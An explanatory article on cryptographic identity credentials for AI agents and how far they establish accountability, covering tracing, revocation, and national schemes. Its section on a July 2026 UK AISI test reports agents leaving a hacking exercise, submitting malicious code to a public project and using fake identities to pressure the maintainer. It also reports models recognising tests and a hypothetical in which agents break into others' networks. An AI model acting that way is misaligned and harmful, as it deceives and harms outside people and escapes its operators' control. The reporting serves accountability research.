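# Operator and developer credentials for AI agents as a basis for accountability

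## What a credential says about an AI agent

Credentials for AI agents are digitally signed statements that tie an agent to the person or company that runs it, or to the company that built it. Interest in them grew from the mid-2020s, mostly out of concern over who answers for the damage an agent does. Because an agent has no legal standing, that has to be a person or company, and the injured party first has to find out which one.

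Here, an agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages, running code or buying things. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which deal only with their users, because agents also deal directly with the outside world, such as a flight-booking site. It also distinguishes them from traditional software, which needs its task spelled out, because agents can work from loose instructions. The term covers both the machine-learning model and its supporting parts, such as memory and the software that lets the model use tools.

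The same agent can run in thousands of copies at once. Each running copy, with its own task, memory and tools, is an agent instance. Instances of the same software can behave quite differently because their users want different things or an attacker has hijacked one of them. The operator is the person or company that starts an agent and gives it its tasks. The developer is the company that built the model or the agent software. An AI company that uses its own agent in-house is both, while a shopkeeper who rents the same agent to answer customers' emails is only an operator.

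### How a signed credential works

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a general design called verifiable credentials. *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.0* (Bernstein, Burnett and colleagues, 2026) explains it with a university degree. The university, called the issuer, writes and signs a claim that Pat is an alumnus. Pat, the holder, keeps the credential and shows it to others. An employer, the verifier, checks it before relying on it.

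The issuer has two linked keys, one private and one public. It uses the private key to compute a signature for this exact text, and anyone who has the public key can check that the signature matches. If Pat changes a single letter, it no longer matches. A credential for an AI agent works the same way, with an identity-checking firm in place of the university and a company that runs agents in place of Pat. The firm looks at the company's registration papers, then signs a statement that a certain agent key belongs to that company. The agent can present the statement to a website and sign something new with its own key to show that it did not copy the statement from another agent.

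*Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2024) divides a website's check of a credential into verification and validation. In verification, the website confirms that the credential has the right format, that the signature is valid and that the issuer has not withdrawn it. In validation, the website decides by its own rules whether to rely on the claims, which depends largely on whether it trusts this issuer on this subject. Sporny and colleagues state that verifying a credential does not establish that its claims are true. If the identity-checking firm accepted a forged document, the credential will still pass verification.

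An issuer cannot delete a credential from the holder's files, so it publishes a list showing which credentials it has revoked. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025) defines the W3C version. Each credential carries the address of a list and a position on it, where the value is 1 if the issuer has revoked the credential and 0 if it has not. The list has at least 131,072 positions, so an issuer who sees someone fetch it cannot easily tell whose credential is being checked. Revocation is permanent, but an issuer that wants a reversible step can suspend the credential instead. Both measures depend on whether the verifier checks the list and how old its copy is. Revocation does not stop the agent from running, but it gives other parties a reason to turn the agent away.

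### Identity binding, certification and agent IDs

A verifiable credential can contain almost any claim, so the format doesn't determine which claims matter for an agent. Chan and colleagues distinguish three things that people often conflate under the term "agent identity".

Identity binding means checking who a person or company is and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. Chan and colleagues compare it to licence plates and registries, which link cars to drivers. A pedestrian cannot read a driver's name off a plate, but the police can look it up. Similarly, an intermediary could hold the operator's name and release it only for limited purposes, such as a legal claim. The person named may bear only part of the blame. For example, an employee who uses an agent may share responsibility with the manager who reviews its work and the company that employs them both. Identity binding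 also doesn't show how an agent will behave, just as a plate doesn't show whether a car will stop at a red light. At most, it gives the person or company responsible a reason to prevent harm. Identity here means only a link to a person or company, and doesn't imply that the AI itself is a lasting actor with its own goals.

Certification concerns the agent rather than its owner. A certificate might state which tools the agent can use, how much it may do without human approval, or how it handles confidential data. The claims can come from the operator or from an outside auditor. A list of tools is much easier to check than a promise about future conduct, and Chan and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet give useful bounds on whether an agent will ever violate a safety constraint. Such claims may also become outdated the longer the agent runs. Certifiers can be unreliable too. TRUSTe, which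 certified websites' privacy policies, often carried out no checks at all, and one study found that the sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than the sites without it.

An agent ID is a unique identifier for one agent instance, plus any information people attach to it, such as certificates and bound identities. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) use an aircraft's tail number as a model. A regulator can use the number to find the maintenance and incident history of that particular aircraft, rather than just its type. Similarly, an agent's identifier contains no evidence about its behaviour, but could lead to such evidence if somebody has collected any.

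### A code change from an unknown agent

Suppose an agent submits a code change to a free software project. The maintainer, who decides which changes go in, has never come across this agent.

Identity binding would give the maintainer somebody to contact, ban or, in a bad case, sue. A weak form of it already exists. GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, requires a human to create each account and makes that person responsible for whatever happens under it. Its corporate terms also allow "machine accounts" that perform only automated tasks, and GitHub holds the owner ultimately responsible for what the machine does. But those terms require little more than a valid email address as evidence of who the owner is. A full identity binding would link the account to a verified legal name.

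Some projects add their own rules. Contributors to the Linux operating system kernel add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit their code. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel's documentation, forbids agents from adding that line. Only a human can add it, and the same human must review all the AI-generated code. The policy makes a person responsible for each change and involves no cryptographic credential for the agent.

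Certification would tell the maintainer something about how the change was made. An auditor might have certified that a programmer reads everything this agent writes before it leaves the company, or that the agent has no access to outside code. An agent ID might show the maintainer that the same instance sent near-identical changes to forty other projects this week, or that a larger agent created this one to do part of a job.

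The maintainer still does not know whether the change is any good. A company with an excellent reputation can submit a bug, and so can an agent even when a tired programmer has approved its every output. To find out, the maintainer can read the code and run tests on it, which, as Chan and colleagues point out, does not require knowing how reliable the agent is in general. Software is unusually easy to check this way. A bank cannot run a payment as a trial to see whether the customer really wanted it, and the recipient of a phone call has no comparable test to run.

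### From agent IDs to "responsibility anchors"

Chan and colleagues' 2024 proposal for agent IDs responded to problems like these. An investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident, and nobody may know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. They recommended only limited experiments, chiefly where agents handle money or contact real people, and wanted services to stay open to agents without IDs. They wrote that before a party can trust an ID, the ID must arrive unaltered, come from its claimed author, and belong to the instance that presents it, and the party must trust the author. An attacker can violate the third condition without forging anything by attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. They add that even an ID that meets all four conditions may not deserve trust.

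By the end of 2025 the emphasis had moved towards responsibility. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) reports on a closed-door workshop of lawyers, former officials and technologists, who warned of a "traceability crisis" as agents pass work to one another across company boundaries. Several wanted to build "responsibility anchors" into agents. The institute uses this phrase for the technical and procedural controls that keep an agent's actions traceable, auditable and attributable as it moves between systems. These controls include more than credentials, because a signed name is of little use to an investigator if nobody kept a log of what the agent did.

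Official and expert bodies took up the principle quickly. By mid-2026 the US standards agency NIST had opened work on agent identity, Singapore's government had made identity a core measure in its framework for agents, and an international meeting of AI safety researchers, companies and government institutes had listed traceable identity among ten principles for managing agents' risks. Adoption by organisations lagged well behind. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave their agents separate identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared access keys, which make it hard to tell one agent's actions from another's. There is also little evidence that identity schemes for agents work. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) judged it too early to assess whether such schemes would be effective or practical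 at scale.

### Who must answer, and what will it do?

In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, written after a meeting of the internet's main engineering standards body, Flanagan (2026) suggests that the most compelling reason to identify an agent may be to settle liability when something goes wrong. Flanagan adds that other purposes call for other information, and that some call for no identification at all, which matters because identifiers can let companies link a person's activities across many services.

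On one view, an identity credential helps establish who must answer for an AI agent's actions, but a stranger who reads it learns very little about the agent itself or what it will do. The credential is mainly useful after harm has occurred. Someone traces the action to an operator, a court finds the operator liable, and the operator pays or an enforcer makes it pay. Any of these steps can fail, including the tracing. Liability also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, whereas under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If tracing, liability and enforcement all work, an operator who expects them may take more care beforehand, and to that extent a credential can affect an agent's behaviour through the operator's incentives.

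Otsuka and colleagues support the second half of the view with an argument from randomness. The same model can give different outputs for the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. This is true, but a system can vary from run to run and still be reliable within known limits. Their better argument is that an agent can be hijacked. An attacker can slip new instructions into the text the agent reads, and the agent may act on them even though its model, operator and credential have not changed.

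A credential names the party behind an AI agent, and how much can be inferred from that about the agent's behaviour is an empirical question. Much of the industry expects a name to offer some assurance. According to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a study of China's national identity system for agents, leading vendors treat "no anonymous agents" as a baseline, register every agent and bind it to a verified human or organisation. There is some sense in this, since people deal more readily with someone they can find again. An operator with a reputation to lose may also choose its agents more carefully, and swindlers may stay away. Chan and colleagues note that identity checks on drivers reassure passengers who would otherwise avoid ride-hailing, but those checks cover the person who will actually drive, whereas an agent's credential names someone other than the agent that will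 act.

Others would assess or limit the agent's behaviour directly. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) separates the identity credential, which covers who is acting and with what authority, from a "profile", which makes a bounded claim about reliability. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) recommends checking the operator's signature and the customer's permission, then adding limits on the action itself: a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo the action. These limits protect a service even if the agent has been hijacked or has no credential. One could easily go further than Loosemore does and argue that only evidence and limits matter, and that identifying who is behind the agent is a distraction.

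That position goes too far. A spending cap limits a loss but does not determine who bears what remains. Evidence about behaviour can go out of date, because an agent's configuration can change between the test and the action. The evidence also needs an identifier, because a good test record is useless to a maintainer who cannot tell whether this agent earned it. That identifier has to stay with the same agent, but it need not be the owner's legal name. The case for requiring the name therefore has to rest on what happens after something goes wrong.

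## What a known operator tells you about how an agent will behave

Suppose a shopkeeper rents an agent to answer customers' emails and gets it a credential that identifies the shop as the owner of the agent's key. Over the next month, the developer replaces the model with a newer one. The shopkeeper rewrites the instructions to make refunds harder to get and connects the agent to the shop's payment account. The agent's memory fills with notes on past customers. Then a stranger sends an email with hidden instructions to refund an order that never existed. Almost everything that shapes the agent's behaviour has now changed, but the credential is still accurate because the shop still owns the key.

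A credential for a single running copy of an agent also can't guarantee how that copy will behave. Companies already issue short-lived credentials to individual running programs, and Otsuka and colleagues note that these prove the program connecting is a trusted one but don't guarantee what it will do next.

An issuer could also put a hash of the agent's instructions in the credential. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A website could then detect that the shopkeeper had rewritten the instructions since the issuer looked at them. But the issuer would have to sign a new credential after every edit, and it can't sign the agent's memory in advance, because the memory changes with each new email. A changed hash also doesn't show whether the edit matters, since it could be a corrected typo or a new rule about refunds.

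### The July 2026 test

In July 2026, agents run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, acted against real people and organisations on the internet, even though everyone behind the agents was known and respectable. AISI was running hacking exercises in which agents had to find protected data inside a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent left the exercise and took such actions in ten of 122 attempts, which used seven models. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model submitted malicious code to a public software project, then used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

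A credential for this agent would have been genuine, naming a British public body as the operator and a leading AI company as the developer. Neither wanted the attack. The maintainer might have wondered why a government testing body was sending code to the project, but the name would not have revealed that the code was malicious. The agent was also posing as other people, so it had no reason to show a credential unless the site demanded one.

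Requiring a verified person behind every account on the site could have helped in one respect, because the agent would have found it harder to invent supporters for its code. Chan and colleagues list identity binding as a defence against such Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many different people.

The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution. AISI accepts that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour, but says some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. It saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. We therefore can't use the incident to estimate how often respectable operators' agents misbehave, but it does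 show that such an agent can do something its operator would never have approved.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 43 runs with Mythos 5, nine of which included actions beyond the intended scope. The operator, developer and model were the same in all 43, so a credential naming them could not have separated the nine from the other 34.

AISI's researchers then tested whether other models would do the same. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

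| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

A credential that named only the developer would look the same for Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5. Naming the model version would help, but even the exact version leaves much of an agent's behavior uncertain. Anthropic replayed the worst run many times without real internet access, starting from different points. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points. When Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people, the figure fell to 13%. Once the attack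 was well under way, similar evidence had hardly any effect. The model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the record showed that it was dealing with real developers. The effect of such evidence therefore depended on how far the attack had progressed, which a credential would not show.

### Signed malware and certified phishing sites

Identity credentials for software and websites are decades older than those for agents, and researchers have measured how often harmful software and websites carry them. The figures below are from 2006 to early 2021, and none concern AI.

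A software publisher can buy a code-signing certificate from a certificate authority, a company that checks the publisher's identity. The publisher uses the certificate to sign its programs, and Windows shows the publisher's name to anyone who installs them. *Certified PUP* (Kotzias, Matic and colleagues, 2015) examined 356,000 suspicious Windows programs from 2006 to 2015. Only 5% to 12% of the signed programs were malware. The rest were "potentially unwanted programs", such as software that fills a computer with advertisements. Certificate authorities had issued the certificates on 99.8% of the signed unwanted programs, and had revoked just 15% of the certificates used for them. Many publishers of unwanted software could evidently pass an identity check.

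In *Certified Malware*, Kim, Kwon and Dumitraș (2017) examined 325 signed malware samples and found that 189 of them (58%) had valid signatures. In most of these cases, someone had apparently stolen the signing key from a legitimate publisher. In others, impostors had obtained certificates in the names of real companies. The name on such a program therefore identified another victim of the attackers.

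Web certificates put the padlock in a browser's address bar. The security firm PhishLabs found them on 49% of phishing sites in the third quarter of 2018, 84% in the last quarter of 2020 and 83% in early 2021. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, published these figures in its quarterly *Phishing Activity Trends Report*. These figures are weaker evidence about identity than the malware studies, because most web certificates confirm only that the holder controls a web address, which is true even of a fraudster who registers a misleading one.

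The 84% is the share of phishing sites that had a certificate. The share of certified sites that were phishing was far smaller, because nearly every honest site also had a certificate by then. To know how much we can learn about a holder from a credential, we need to know how common the credential is among honest parties as well as harmful ones.

### Do harmful operators avoid credentials?

The best argument that an operator's identity helps predict an agent's behaviour is that people who plan harm prefer not to give their names. If so, a credential is a good sign even though nobody has examined the agent. The low share of malware among signed programs fits this argument but doesn't prove it, because the sample contained only suspicious programs.

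An invented example shows how strong the argument can be. Suppose there are 10,000 operators, of whom 5% intend harm. Of the honest operators, 90% carry credentials. So do 20% of the harmful ones, perhaps because they are careless or are using someone else's name. The first two rows of the table show the result. The last two show the result if 90% of the harmful operators find a way to get credentials.

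| Group | Honest | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| With credentials, if 20% of harmful operators have them | 8,550 | 100 | 1.2% |
| Without credentials, same case | 950 | 400 | 30% |
| With credentials, if 90% of harmful operators have them | 8,550 | 450 | 5% |
| Without credentials, same case | 950 | 50 | 5% |

In the first case the credential is quite informative. A website that admits only credentialed agents cuts the share of harmful operators from 5% to about 1.2%. Even in this case, though, most of the operators it turns away are honest (950, compared with 400 harmful ones).

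In the second case the credential reveals nothing about intent. The general formula is

share harmful among credentialed operators = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*g*),

where *p* is the share of all operators who intend harm, *h* is the share of harmful operators with credentials and *g* is the share of honest operators with them. When *h* equals *g*, the formula reduces to *p*, which is what the website knew before it looked at any credential. How strictly the issuer checks documents matters only so far as it keeps *h* below *g*.

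There is reason to doubt that *h* would stay at 20%. It depends on what a false or stolen identity costs on the market for them, and on what a credential is worth. If banks and shops start to accept credentialed agents with little further checking, a fraudster has more to gain from getting a credential. Something like this seems to have happened with web certificates, which became free and automatic in the 2010s and soon appeared on most phishing sites. A credential that requires a company's registration papers should be harder to abuse, though the stolen signing keys show that a fraudster can sometimes avoid submitting any papers.

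The argument also covers only operators who intend harm. Suppose that 3% of agents cause a serious accident each year, whoever runs them. If the 8,650 credentialed operators in the first case run one agent each, they cause about 260 accidents a year, while only 100 of them mean harm. Screening out the other 400 harmful operators doesn't change the 3% rate. Operators who get a credential are plausibly more careful in other ways, but nobody seems to have measured this for agents, and AISI, whose work is testing AI systems, is some evidence against it. The July attack counts as an accident because its operator meant no harm.

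### What evidence about behaviour would add

A maintainer who wants to know what an agent is likely to do needs evidence about the agent itself, starting with test results. The results for the eight models would give a maintainer good reason to treat Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 differently, whereas knowing only that both come from Anthropic would not.

But results depend heavily on the test. In AISI's 100 simulated exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 attempted an attack in 1% of runs or fewer. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four earlier incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. It built tests from these incidents and from other companies' cases, including one involving OpenAI and the AI-software host Hugging Face. In those tests, the same two models took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery in AISI's exercises,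 but Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often continued the attack when they resumed the original incident from a summary. A certificate that reported only one of these tests would badly mislead its reader.

Models can also recognise tests. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer Anthropic models, which attacked less, also suspected far more often that they were being tested, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret in either direction. Asking the model does not solve the problem. When the researchers put the question separately, Mythos 5 often answered that the attack would harm a real person, then carried it out anyway when they let it continue the task. AISI describes tests for this kind of misbehaviour as still at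 an early stage, and as a much harder scientific problem than testing what a model can do.

Certification can tie a test result to a particular configuration, and it can cover an agent's limits as well as its conduct. A limit such as "this agent cannot reach the internet" is easier to check than a claim about conduct, but it still has to be true when the agent runs. In all four incidents that Anthropic assessed, the model had no internet access according to the instructions, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four.

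A track record comes from real use, but it must be very long to rule out rare failures. If an agent completes *n* independent tasks without a serious failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in 10,000, it would need some 30,000 clean tasks, all in conditions like those it will face next. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe as the four it already knew of. That is reassuring about the work in those transcripts, but it is weaker evidence of how an agent will behave with a new tool or on a harder task. When the developer replaces the model, much of the record no longer applies.

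## Tracing an action back to a person or company

Test results and a track record can help someone decide whether to deal with an agent, but someone the agent has already harmed needs the name of a person or company. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* argues that nothing else is enough in law. Even a victim who observed everything an anonymous agent did has nobody to sue, and damage to the agent's reputation doesn't compensate anyone. The paper divides the tracing process into two links, from the action to the agent and from the agent to a person or company. Each link takes several steps, most of which must happen before anyone knows there will be a dispute.

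Suppose an agent messages a hotel to cancel a tour group's booking of forty rooms. The hotel sells the rooms to other guests, the group arrives anyway, and the hotel spends €12,000 putting the group up elsewhere. The tour company never asked for the cancellation, so the hotel wants to find whoever ran the agent.

### From a cancelled booking to a name

The trace depends on the issuer's check of the operator's identity months earlier. The operator provides a company's registration papers, or a passport and a live face scan, and the issuer keeps a record of a real person or company. If the operator used forged papers or paid a stranger to do the face scan, the trace will lead to the wrong person.

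The issuer then signs a credential for the agent's key, ideally after the agent has proved that the key is its own by signing a random number. Malware on the operator's computer can substitute an attacker's key for the agent's at this step, so that the operator unknowingly vouches for the attacker's agent. A probably more common problem is that many organisations share access keys among their agents, and an action taken with a shared key can be traced only to the company.

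When the agent sends the cancellation, it signs the exact text, the time and the recipient's address with its private key. How much the hotel can prove depends on how often the agent signs. An agent may sign once per message, once per request, once per session or never, as when it telephones the front desk. If it signed only when it connected, the hotel can show that it connected at 14:02 but not that it cancelled anything.

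A stolen key can be worse than a missing signature because it leads the trace to the victim of the theft. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Binding Agent ID* that a thief who has an agent's key can run an entirely different program and sign its output with a valid signature. The same problem arises with malware signed with a stolen key.

The hotel should also keep its own copy of the signed message, the credential, and a record of whether the issuer had revoked the credential at the time. The operator may have a log, but it also has the most reason to delete one. A court can rely on the hotel's copy because the hotel doesn't have the agent's private key and so could not have produced the signature. But the copy shows only what the agent sent. The instructions that led to the message are in the operator's records, and they may be the only evidence of whether the operator was careless.

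At this point the hotel may have a key and know who issued the credential, but not have the name of the person or company behind the agent, because many designs keep the name out of the credential. To get the name, the hotel needs a court order or some other lawful demand that requires the issuer to disclose it. This fails if the issuer has closed, is outside the court's jurisdiction or kept poor records. It also isn't worth pursuing if the lawyers would cost more than the hotel lost.

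In court, the hotel has to show that the agent's key signed the message, that the credential covers that key, and that the issuer gave the credential to this company. The company can accept all of this and reply that someone stole the key, that a stranger's email hijacked the agent, or that an employee ran the agent without permission. The last excuse is plausible. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, believe that most organisations now use agents that nobody approved, often without the directors' knowledge. The signature proves only that someone or something used the key, and liability law determines whether the company has to pay.

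Small weaknesses add up over these six steps. If each step independently works 95% of the time, the whole trace works 0.95⁶ ≈ 74% of the time. If one step works only half the time and the rest still work 95% of the time, the figure falls to 39%. An expensive identity check therefore does little good if the hotel deletes its logs after a month.

### Agents that start other agents

The hotel dealt with a single agent. A travel company's agent might instead pass the job to a booking agent at another firm, and that agent might start a third to send the message. To trace that message, the hotel needs a signed record of each handover, showing who gave which permission to whom. No handover should widen the permissions, so an agent that may only read bookings can't authorise another agent to cancel them.

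OAuth, a widely used standard that lets one program act for a user on another company's service, handles one handover well. In April 2026 Otsuka and colleagues found no standard in use that could verify a longer chain of handovers. If a firm in the middle doesn't sign its handover, the hotel can trace the message only to the last agent whose signature it can check. It must then ask that agent's operator who ordered the job, and the operator may not know.

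An agent often shares its key with the sub-agents it starts. In China's national identity system, sub-agents share a key by design when they run through the same connecting software, so a trace leads to the whole cluster. This is enough to identify the operator, but not which sub-agent sent the message. Copying an agent together with its key also produces two agents with indistinguishable signatures. Otsuka and colleagues note that preventing this requires hardware, which could mean a chip that uses the key but never releases it.

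Actions are even harder to trace when agents merge. If two firms' agents pool their memories and continue as a single program that holds both keys, that program can sign with either key, whichever firm's instructions it is following. The signature may then name the wrong firm even though nobody has stolen or forged anything.

### A home network and a defence contractor

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a story set in 2030. A householder accepts an offer from the Claude app to speed up the home internet. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the connection, and others consult a network analysis service that runs on GPT-7. A cluster of Qwen agents, which run on a small, cheap open model, probes the router and looks for nearby access points. Alexa, which manages the house, coordinates with them and reports after twenty minutes that the connection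 could be 60% better.

Three months later, two FBI agents knock on the door. The home network has been using other people's networks, including a defence contractor's, through a setup weakness and default passwords. The householder asks Claude to investigate. It turns out that the Qwen agents consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service, and passed data to the Claude and GPT agents, which worked out proposals together. An agent using the name "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the proposals. MeshBoost maintains that its AIs only relay users' data. The Qwen agents shut down months ago, and nobody recognises build 3847.20b.

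The FBI found the house, presumably from network records and without any agent credentials, but the actions can't be traced further than that. Nobody can say who supplied the data about the contractor's network unless MeshBoost kept a record. Whatever the Qwen agents recorded probably disappeared with them, and because anyone can run an open model, the name Qwen doesn't identify an operator. The joint proposals don't show which company's agents contributed what. The missing approval matters most because it let the plan go ahead, and an unsigned build number is just text that any program could have written. If the router had accepted only signed instructions and kept a copy of each, the investigators could at least have looked up the key.

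Arbel and colleagues use the story to ask how many AI actors it contains. Finding the responsible person or company, which they call the problem of thin identity, often doesn't require an answer. The original Claude and its seventeen copies can all be traced to the same household's account, whether they count as one agent or eighteen. The count matters when agents with different owners mix, because a mistake then leads investigators to the wrong owner. They also want "thick" identity, which would identify AIs as lasting actors in their own right. To provide both kinds of identity, they propose a new kind of company, run by AIs for human owners.

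### Binding Agent ID

Lin and colleagues designed Binding Agent ID to make a stolen key useless on its own. An agent's identifier combines a digital fingerprint of its code, a hash of its configuration, its owner's user number and a name. A public blockchain stores the record. A thief who has the key but runs a different program can't produce the proof that other parties expect.

That proof comes from a zero-knowledge virtual machine. This is software that runs a program and also produces a mathematical proof that this exact program gave this output. Others can check the proof without seeing the private data. The process starts with the owner's face, which the software turns into a list of 128 numbers, *v*. The program compares it with the list on file, *w*, and accepts the owner if

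(*v* · *w*) / (‖*v*‖ ‖*w*‖) ≥ *τ*,

where *τ* is the threshold for a match. The agent then proves that its configuration matches the hash on the blockchain. After that, each turn of the task gets its own proof, which includes a check of the previous one, so nobody can drop or reorder a turn. The language model usually runs on another company's servers, so the design also calls for proof that each reply really came from there.

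Lin and colleagues measured a prototype on a computer with an Apple M1 chip.

| Stage | Running the program | Making the proof | Size of proof | Checking the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face check | 9 ms | 15.0 s | 238 KB | 14 ms |
| Configuration check | 13 ms | 31.4 s | 488 KB | 28 ms |
| Turn 1 | 17 ms | 40.1 s | 737 KB | 43 ms |
| Turn 2 | 19 ms | 37.7 s | 987 KB | 74 ms |
| Turn 3 | 15 ms | 38.3 s | 1,236 KB | 93 ms |

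The proof from the third turn covers everything before it, and a website can check it in under a tenth of a second. The agent's side does nearly all the computation, with 162 seconds of proving for 73 milliseconds of running. If each further turn added the same proving time and proof size, a hundred-turn task would take over an hour to prove on this machine and produce a proof of about 25 MB. Lin and colleagues see the design as suited to high-security uses until it gets faster.

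Blockchain fees are based on units called gas. Registering an agent took 507,763 units, and each later change to its details took 128,837, so a shopkeeper who rewrote the agent's instructions every week would pay a fee each time.

A proof of which code ran doesn't reveal a hijacking, because a hijacked agent still runs the right code. The face check establishes that two lists of numbers match, so a thief who controls the device and can read the stored list might submit it twice, unless the camera hardware prevents this. The check also suits people better than companies. The example agent in the paper belongs to a laptop retailer's sales division, so presumably an employee would have to use their own face.

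### Split knowledge in China

The Chinese design focuses more on who can learn the operator's name. The system's architect and staff of state bodies that help run it co-wrote *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, which gives the third quarter of 2026 as the public launch date. The paper is frank about the system's limits, but outsiders can't test the system.

The Ministry of Public Security checks a person's identity once, with a face scan. It then sends a reference number, without the person's name, to the State Information Center, a body under the national planning commission. The number stays the same whenever the person deals with the Center, but the ministry gives other services different numbers for them. The Center links the number to the keys of the person's agents. The ministry can therefore match the number to a name, and the Center can match it to the agents. For a company, the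 state's business registration service does the identity check instead.

When a service requires it, the agent sends a fresh signed proof with each request, showing that a verified person or company is behind the agent. The service keeps the proof but doesn't learn the name. If the Center has revoked the credential, the next such request fails. To trace an agent, a legal authority first compels the Center to hand over the number and then compels the ministry to match it to a name. A thief or corrupt official with access to only one of the two databases can't connect an agent to a person.

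Binding Agent ID also keeps legal names off the blockchain, but it publishes a list of all the agents that belong to one user number. Anyone who learns who owns one of those agents can therefore find that owner's other agents. Services in the Chinese system don't see any number that connects a person's agents, unless the agents share a key. The Center does see such a number. It could compile a profile of everything one person's agents are registered to do, and would need only the ministry's answer to attach a name to it. The Chinese system also has no proof of which code ran, so a thief who has an agent's key can act in the agent's name until the Center revokes the credential.

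### Estonia's register and the internet's standards

Estonia wants to extend its national digital identity system to AI agents. The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (June 2026) describes "AI ID codes" that would let an agent act for a person or company within set limits, such as viewing data without changing it or preparing payments up to a certain sum. In *Built for Delegation*, Ilves (2026) writes that the plan gives agents no legal personhood and only builds on the ways Estonians already delegate authority to one another. Ilves was responding to some newspapers that had interpreted the plan as giving bots legal rights.

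According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), Estonia originally planned to let companies as well as individuals register AI agents, and each person could have had several. By the autumn, the plan had been narrowed so that only individuals could register at first, with one agent each. A shared register would let the authorities check who an agent belongs to. Experts warned that the scheme could create security risks and miss its goals. The cabinet still approved the bill on 12 November, as Teige reports in *Estonia's Code for AI* (2026).

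*Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), in the Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости, reports that the bill's code is meant to make clear whether a person or their agent has acted, and to ensure that the agent's actions are safe, controlled and linked to that person. A code can help link an action to a person, but it can't make the action safe. It also wouldn't help the hotel, because a travel company couldn't register its agent. Even for individuals, a register covers only the identity check and the link to an agent. Unless the agent also signs its actions with a key tied to the code, anyone who learns the code can quote it.

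Signatures that work between companies also need common technical standards. In April 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, had a draft called AIMS that combined existing standards into one scheme for agents. Otsuka and colleagues rated it a partial solution. It was a submission from individuals rather than an agreed standard, and parts of its security section were still to be written. The most mature option was SPIFFE, which issues short-lived credentials to running programs but doesn't cover what they are allowed to do.

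Blycha and colleagues found that, as of November, protocols could show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but still not who is legally responsible for it. They propose an independent register that links every agent to a legal person. No protocol could settle responsibility by itself, but a standard could require each signed action to identify an issuer that a court can question.

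### The privacy objection

A law requiring every agent to show its owner's name would affect sensitive tasks as well as routine ones like booking hotels. People use agents to look up clinics and divorce lawyers. A hospital employee might use one to send a journalist evidence of false billing, and a dissident might use one to publish accounts of police violence. Under such a law, some of these people would do without the agent, and others would abandon the task altogether.

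The usual response is to keep the name confidential, as China's system does, and disclose it only under a legal order. This helps some of these people much more than others.

The person looking up clinics gains the most, since no website or advertiser receives the name and no hacker can steal it from them. But each agent in the Chinese system has the same public address everywhere, so services can pool their records and build a profile of it. If an agent books appointments for one household, the bookings themselves may also reveal which household it is. Using a separate address for each service would make it harder to pool records, but also harder for services to warn one another about a harmful agent.

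Sealing the hospital employee's name protects them only as long as the hospital can't get an order to unseal it. In a country where an employer can get that order just by alleging a breach of confidence, a sealed name is not much better than a public one. The employee also might not find out in time to object, because the Chinese system doesn't notify people when an authority traces them during legal proceedings.

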